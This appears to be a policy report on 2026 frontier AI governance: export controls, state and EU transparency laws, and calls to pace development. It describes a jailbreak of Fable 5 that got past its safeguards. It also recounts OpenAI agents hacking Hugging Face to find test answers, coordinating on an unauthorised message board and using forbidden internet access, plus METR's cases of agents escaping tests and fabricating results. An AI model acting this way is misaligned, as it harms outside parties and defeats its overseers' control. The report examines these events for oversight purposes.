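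Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using fear as marketing. The first charge fits poorly with the proposal's thresholds, which would put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare small competitors. Anthropic does benefit commercially when people believe its models are extraordinarily powerful, though the British tests support its main claim about Mythos Preview. Amodei rejects the view that AI needs better marketing, and calls public concern in response to honest warnings "democratic accountability working as it should".

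### The export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

Accounts differ on whether the government suspended access for everyone or only for foreigners. The order covered only foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone in order to comply.

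Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find such flaws too, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. This account comes from a company defending its product, but the government didn't publish its own evidence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

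The order was binding, but its legal basis was uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters to chip companies about particular customers, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

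Lutnick allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about security problems and computing power for its tests. None of these promises limits how capable the next model can be. The ban on foreign employees using the model was the part of the order most likely to slow research, and it lasted at most 18 days.

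OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a legal order when two White House offices asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the model.

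The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company planned to release the model generally within weeks and that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the order against Anthropic. But after the government forced a rival's products offline, even a formally voluntary request from the White House was hard to refuse.

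Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI suggests that capability mattered too, although only Anthropic faced a compulsory order.

### What persuaded officials

Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials when it published its announcement. The bank meeting took place that same day, before Britain's AI Security Institute published its test. Private briefings by the company are therefore the most likely cause of the government's first response, and neither public opinion nor the British test can explain it.

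The security agencies' own experience may have mattered more later. Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the NSA had said the model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If true, this would have alarmed officials far more than a simulation in Britain. But it is a secondhand remark about a secret test, and outsiders can't judge how impressive the result was without knowing the test's conditions.

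The British test probably confirmed what officials already believed. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April score, yet it stayed available to the public. If the test results had driven policy, it should have caused similar alarm. The comparison is imperfect because the public version of GPT-5.5 may refuse requests that the model answered for the institute's testers.

Bessent's role also mattered. He was responsible for the financial system and thought the government was responding too slowly, according to E&E News. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about banks and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. A general warning about AI would have given Bessent less reason to act than a specific threat to institutions he oversaw. The Amazon report that led to the export controls was also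 specific, and also reached officials before the public knew about it.

### Why officials guarded the capability

A model that finds software flaws is useful for repairing them. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. A government that stopped such models from improving would give up better tools for its defenders and spies, with no assurance that foreign developers were stopping too. Controlling access appears to avoid this choice, because friendly organisations can use the model while enemies can't.

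Officials could also control access quickly. Lutnick could restrict two models with a letter, whereas a general limit on development would probably have needed a new law and the support of an administration that disliked regulation. The White House still saw beating China in AI as an existential priority, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic encouraged this view in its announcement by calling the new cyber abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". Officials who believed the whole announcement could reasonably have concluded that America needed to build the next model sooner.

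Controlling access to a model helps when the danger depends on who uses it. It helps much less if the model might act against its users' wishes, because trusted organisations could lose control of it too. Anthropic's announcement in April was mainly about attackers misusing Mythos Preview, and the government responded by trying to keep the model away from them.

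## Laws and company policies that require publication

California already had a law on frontier AI when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, effective January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its AI Act. Anthropic chose to disclose publicly what Mythos Preview could do, and these laws make some such disclosure mandatory. They differ most in what an authority can do after it learns something alarming.

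### How stricter bills became transparency laws

In October 2024 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst wary of heavy regulation, proposed in Time magazine that developers tell the public whenever a model still in development first shows a major new capability. They also proposed that developers publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking each model safe, and that employees who report dangers have legal protection. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become, but both thought outsiders knew too little about what was happening inside the companies.

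Newsom had just vetoed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047. It would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex, a database of bills. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a lighter framework that would require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and a summary of how they had tested each new model. It would also make lying about compliance illegal. Anthropic wanted few detailed requirements because testing methods were changing too quickly to write into law.

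SB 53 closely resembles that framework. *SB 53*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lists its sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But the law left out the main thing Kokotajlo and Ball had asked for. A developer doesn't have to tell the public about a dangerous capability until it releases the model, even if it discovered the capability months earlier.

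New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. An early text from the New York State Senate required safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing it that December and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law omits both requirements. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

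In both states, then, the publication requirements are what remained of a stronger proposal. This doesn't prove that transparency requirements displaced stricter rules, at least in California, where SB 1047 had failed before anyone introduced SB 53. The case is stronger in New York, where the governor and legislators replaced stricter rules with transparency requirements in a single negotiation.

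Illinois brought the audit requirement back in SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill had stalled in April 2025 and returned 13 months later, a month after the Mythos Preview announcement. The announcement may have helped, but legislators didn't need it to act because they already had laws to copy. New York had finished its law in March, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois took most of its text from California and New York.

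### What developers have to report

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025, text from AGORA) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same thresholds.

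All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

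The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers have had to evaluate these models since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A Code of Practice details how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

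| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | California's thresholds, for models developed or operating in New York | California's thresholds | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
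| Goes to the public | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit | Under the Code, summaries where needed to reduce risk |
| Goes only to a regulator | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents; full model reports under the Code |
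| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Models used only internally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

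It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, but the Act mostly regulates models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that never leaves the company might be exempt. The California and New York laws are clearer. They require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can choose a different schedule in California by informing the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

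The public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries or the incident reports, even on request. Each state will instead publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying companies.

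The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four parts require actual harm: injury or death from stolen model weights, injury or death from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hack of Hugging Face alarmed much of the industry, but it would fall under the fourth part only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. Lawyers could disagree about whether they did, and the question might not be settled within the 72-hour reporting deadline.

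None of the state laws requires developers to disclose how fast their AI research is progressing. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up concerned neither a weapon nor an incident, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept it private. Automated AI research could create catastrophic risks, and a developer that assessed those risks would have to report the assessment. But the laws don't require it to measure how much of its research AI now does. The New York regulator might be able to close this gap without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency.

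Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment on the grounds that the details could help competitors, which would probably qualify as protecting trade secrets. The laws therefore leave much of the conflict between informing the public and keeping information from rivals unresolved. However, they remove one disadvantage of voluntary disclosure, because every large competitor has to publish the same kinds of document.

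Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have together set a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their models in all three.

### What happens after a worrying report

In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to report, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. The law provides no consequence for a dangerous capability itself, so a developer that reports one truthfully and follows its framework has done everything the law requires. California's legislature acknowledged this in the act, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

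New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only such details as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither state can refuse permission on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

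From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything they have published under the act. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on companies' own accounts to independent verification.

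The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework, but doesn't have to decide whether that framework is good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit after a reckless release if its framework permitted it. The audit is still useful to anyone hoping for a binding limit, since auditors would gain experience inside the companies and could later check a stricter rule.

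Only the EU can take a model off the market. To see what difference this makes, suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue finds that its next model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer already uses the model in its own research and plans to release it in two months.

California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents doesn't apply to this discovery, which isn't an incident because the model has neither hurt anyone nor deceived its developer. If the developer has assessed the risk from internal use, it sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services in the next quarterly batch. The office must restrict access to the summary and can't order the developer to do anything. The provision of SB 53 that lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government doesn't mention internal-use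 summaries.

The developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model. If it leaves out safeguards that its framework requires, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or 0.002% of the company's annual revenue. The developer could also weaken the framework first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Voters would learn of the danger at about the time they could start using the model.

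In Europe, a developer that had signed the Code would send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before putting it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office could then run its own evaluation, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission could appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and could request access to the model, including its source code.

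If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, the European Commission's *Article 93* would let the Commission request safeguards. It could also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission and the developer might negotiate first, and the Commission could make any safeguards the developer offered legally binding. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that ignored the request could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which in this example is $1.5 billion.

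The Commission may request these measures but doesn't have to. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it to build a successor. The Commission might try to regulate development itself by requesting safeguards, since Article 55 covers risks from development, but Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run. The power to request these measures has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use it.

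The Code of Practice comes closer to limiting development. Its signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for this judgement, so the strength of the limit depends on the criteria it chooses.

### No federal duty

No federal law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. Trump's June order on testing is voluntary, and so is the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September.

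The most developed attempt to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a federal official, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that hid an incident for a year could owe $365 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

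*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, describes three tiers of developer. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on their models and on incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. The highest tier, for which those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, would include roughly five companies.

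Those companies would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit. The analysis calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", which seems fair because most of its duties concern reporting and checking. But if verifiers could declare a risk unacceptable, Congress could base a later limit on their findings.

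Companies might also have to disclose less than they do now if Congress passed a weaker reporting law that overrode state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Publishing risks instead of promising to pause

Some people worry that companies and legislators will treat disclosure as a substitute for restraint. A company that publishes its risks can look responsible while continuing as before, and a legislator who has voted for transparency can claim to have dealt with the problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example, because one revision added disclosures and removed a promise to stop development.

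In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for safety work. It also dropped the earlier pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

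Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

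The first of these arguments is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is reasonable. But it supports a promise to pause if others do, which rivals could have matched. A promise to pause when ahead is much less useful to them. Anthropic may also rarely have a significant lead, given how quickly GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview in the British tests, and it decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

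Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but that he saw it as a sign that safety methods weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In this respect the revision made disclosure less useful for restraint, because a published risk assessment works as a trigger only if someone has agreed in advance what happens when the risk reaches a certain level.

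It isn't clear how much restraint Anthropic gave up, because nobody knows whether it would have kept the old pledge once a pause became expensive. If it was likely to abandon that pledge, the promise may have given outsiders false confidence. The new reports also give critics information they lacked before. In November, Cotra cited Anthropic's own policy to criticize the company, which could embarrass Anthropic but not oblige it to slow down.

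The state laws fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but this may not solve the problem. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking the policy doesn't necessarily break the law. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer risks a lawsuit if it commits to pausing at a specific threshold and then changes its mind, but not if it only promises to "consider appropriate measures." There is no evidence that this incentive influenced version 3.0 of the policy, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the changes. But the incentive will affect every company that writes such a framework, unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework has to contain.

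### Compliance so far

Before the laws took effect, companies' disclosures were uneven and in some respects getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers and others rate developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had also revised their criteria, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The index covers many subjects besides catastrophic risk, including training data and energy use.

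The first public dispute about SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

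OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models with both high cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It believed this model lacked that autonomy. Both readings may be defensible, which shows how much a developer gains by writing the rules it will later have to follow. But the Midas Project could allege a violation of law only because OpenAI was legally required to publish a framework and follow it. A year earlier, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise.

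The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. People outside the state government also can't see how many incidents companies have reported or how good the confidential risk summaries are, so they can't yet tell how well the law is working. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois could settle a similar dispute by examining what the company had done, but the auditor's report on a model released that spring might not appear until well after the company had replaced the model.

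## The Hugging Face incident reports and the calls to slow down, July to October 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the system was its own. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the answers to the test. This became the best-known AI incident of 2026, and the public heard about it because the victim was outside the company responsible. California's law would not have brought it to public attention, because the state keeps companies' incident reports confidential.

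OpenAI gave few details at first. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say when it would appear.

### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside an independent report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

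Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggested that one or two agents were involved, but about 700 took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised.

OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was embarrassing for the company. Some agents had recognised that they were probably attacking a target outside their task and had carried on. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that keeping safeguards ahead of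 the risks might require "pacing capabilities when needed". Forlini (2026) pointed out the same day, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results or did things their users didn't want. METR wants developers to track such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

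### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone.

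The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. A rough count that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

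Many of the signatories did not want a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

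The letter's mild wording helped it attract such a varied group. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that it was still "softpedaling". He wanted the signatories to say that society might need to stop before automated research got out of control. Zvi agreed with him on the substance but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

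### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI slowed some of its own work that summer. Altman said the hack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was paused for a little more than two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and shut down the research model that had led the attack.

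When OpenAI tightened its safeguards, it gave both the hack and Astra's capabilities as reasons, so the hack alone does not explain the company's caution. The pause was also short, since OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and it did not limit how capable the model could be.

In its safety policy, OpenAI has promised to stop development at a threshold it labels "critical" until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the hack might have crossed this threshold, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. As with Anthropic's policy, the company that would have to stop also decided whether the threshold had been crossed.

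Pachocki sounded more worried than the company's release schedule suggested. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face hack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

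He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

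His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier developers accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

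Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. How much a country would sacrifice depends on its lead and on whether its rival slows down too.

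Amodei's competitors replied to his essay within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators as well. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but also wanted to accelerate and spread AI's benefits. By 16 September, ABC News was listing pushback from Trump, profit and competition with China among the obstacles to a slowdown.

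### What changed people's minds

The letter is about automated AI research and doesn't mention the hack, though the two came only a week apart. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause, and it cited its own work on recursive self-improvement when it endorsed the letter. OpenAI helped to write the text. Rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on the wording, so the letter may well have been under way before anyone knew about the hack.

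The hack may still have attracted signatures. One OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown the need to put more resources into alignment. Another, Leo Gao, wrote instead about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, guessed that many things had contributed to a general unease among many people. Nobody seems to have surveyed the signatories about their reasons, and the published comments are only a selection.

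The August reports came too late to influence the original signatories. They probably had more effect on what followed, since Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details.

Amodei's essay is better evidence for the effect of disclosure. He named the hack as a reason to slow down and linked to METR's investigation when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". The head of a rival company was therefore using an account published by evaluators to argue for slowing down. He had signed the July letter, which asked only for the ability to slow down, and six weeks later he wanted an actual slowdown.

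That order of events suggests the reports changed his mind, but the evidence is weaker because his other reason was the acceleration of AI research, which Amodei could watch inside Anthropic without reading anyone's disclosure. He was also trying to persuade others, and a hack at a competitor is a more vivid argument than private figures on research speed. The hack probably made him more worried about a danger he already took seriously.

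Altman's views seem to have changed more. Axios described him as a leading proponent of accelerating AI, yet after the hack he talked about slowing down to give society time to adapt. But he learned about the hack from his own staff, so he would have known about it even if OpenAI had kept it secret. His change of mind is evidence that incidents matter, but it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing them.

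Musk's endorsement is the weakest evidence of the three. He had already signed the call for a pause in 2023, so supporting a slowdown was not a new position for him. Anthropic was also a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported.

There is less sign that the hack moved legislators. Altman visited Congress on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's admission. When reporters asked whether the attack had come up, he replied "not really", according to notes reproduced in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, though he had reasons to play the subject down. Representative Ted Lieu did connect the July letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch, so at least one legislator used a disclosure to argue for a law.

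### Why an incident can persuade when a test score doesn't

A high score on a hacking test shows what a model can do when asked. The hack made it harder for sceptics to reply that such tests are easier than reality, as they could about the British evaluation of Mythos Preview, which used an undefended network. OpenAI wrote that the hack implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

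The agents also attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack. Restricting access to trusted users, the government's response to Mythos Preview, would not have helped, because the developer itself had lost control of the agents. The hack therefore supported an argument for slower development that the spring's test results had not supported.

People also had good reasons to believe the reports. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, whereas companies choose which test results to publish. OpenAI then admitted to failures that made it look careless.

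Cotra, who tests AI models for a living and helped to investigate the hack, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that some of the findings had surprised her and that the incident was "a major warning shot". She already knew the models' scores well, so her surprise suggests that the scores had left out something important.

Still, a single incident does not show how often agents behave this way, while test scores let people compare models and follow trends. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so a sceptic can blame the incident on one company's mistakes. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but said that similar, milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

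Test scores persuade some experts. Dawn Song, an AI researcher at Meta, gave results on two hacking benchmarks as part of her reason for supporting the letter. The hack doesn't seem to have changed the general public's views much, since American opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good barely moved between March and September. It most influenced people in the industry, who could follow the technical details and imagine the same thing happening at their own company.

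### An accord without legal force

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nadella attended but didn't sign.

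The one-page text sets out four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They should also hire an outside auditor or evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. But the accord doesn't include a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

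The accord includes a request that companies ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This clause is the best sign that the summer's incidents influenced the text, because that is what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. A company could follow the accord fully and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

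The hack may have encouraged this result. Someone who reads that agents escaped from a badly secured test will naturally ask for better security and closer monitoring. The case for slower development also depends on showing that agents are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. Amodei made that argument, but the accord deals only with security and monitoring.

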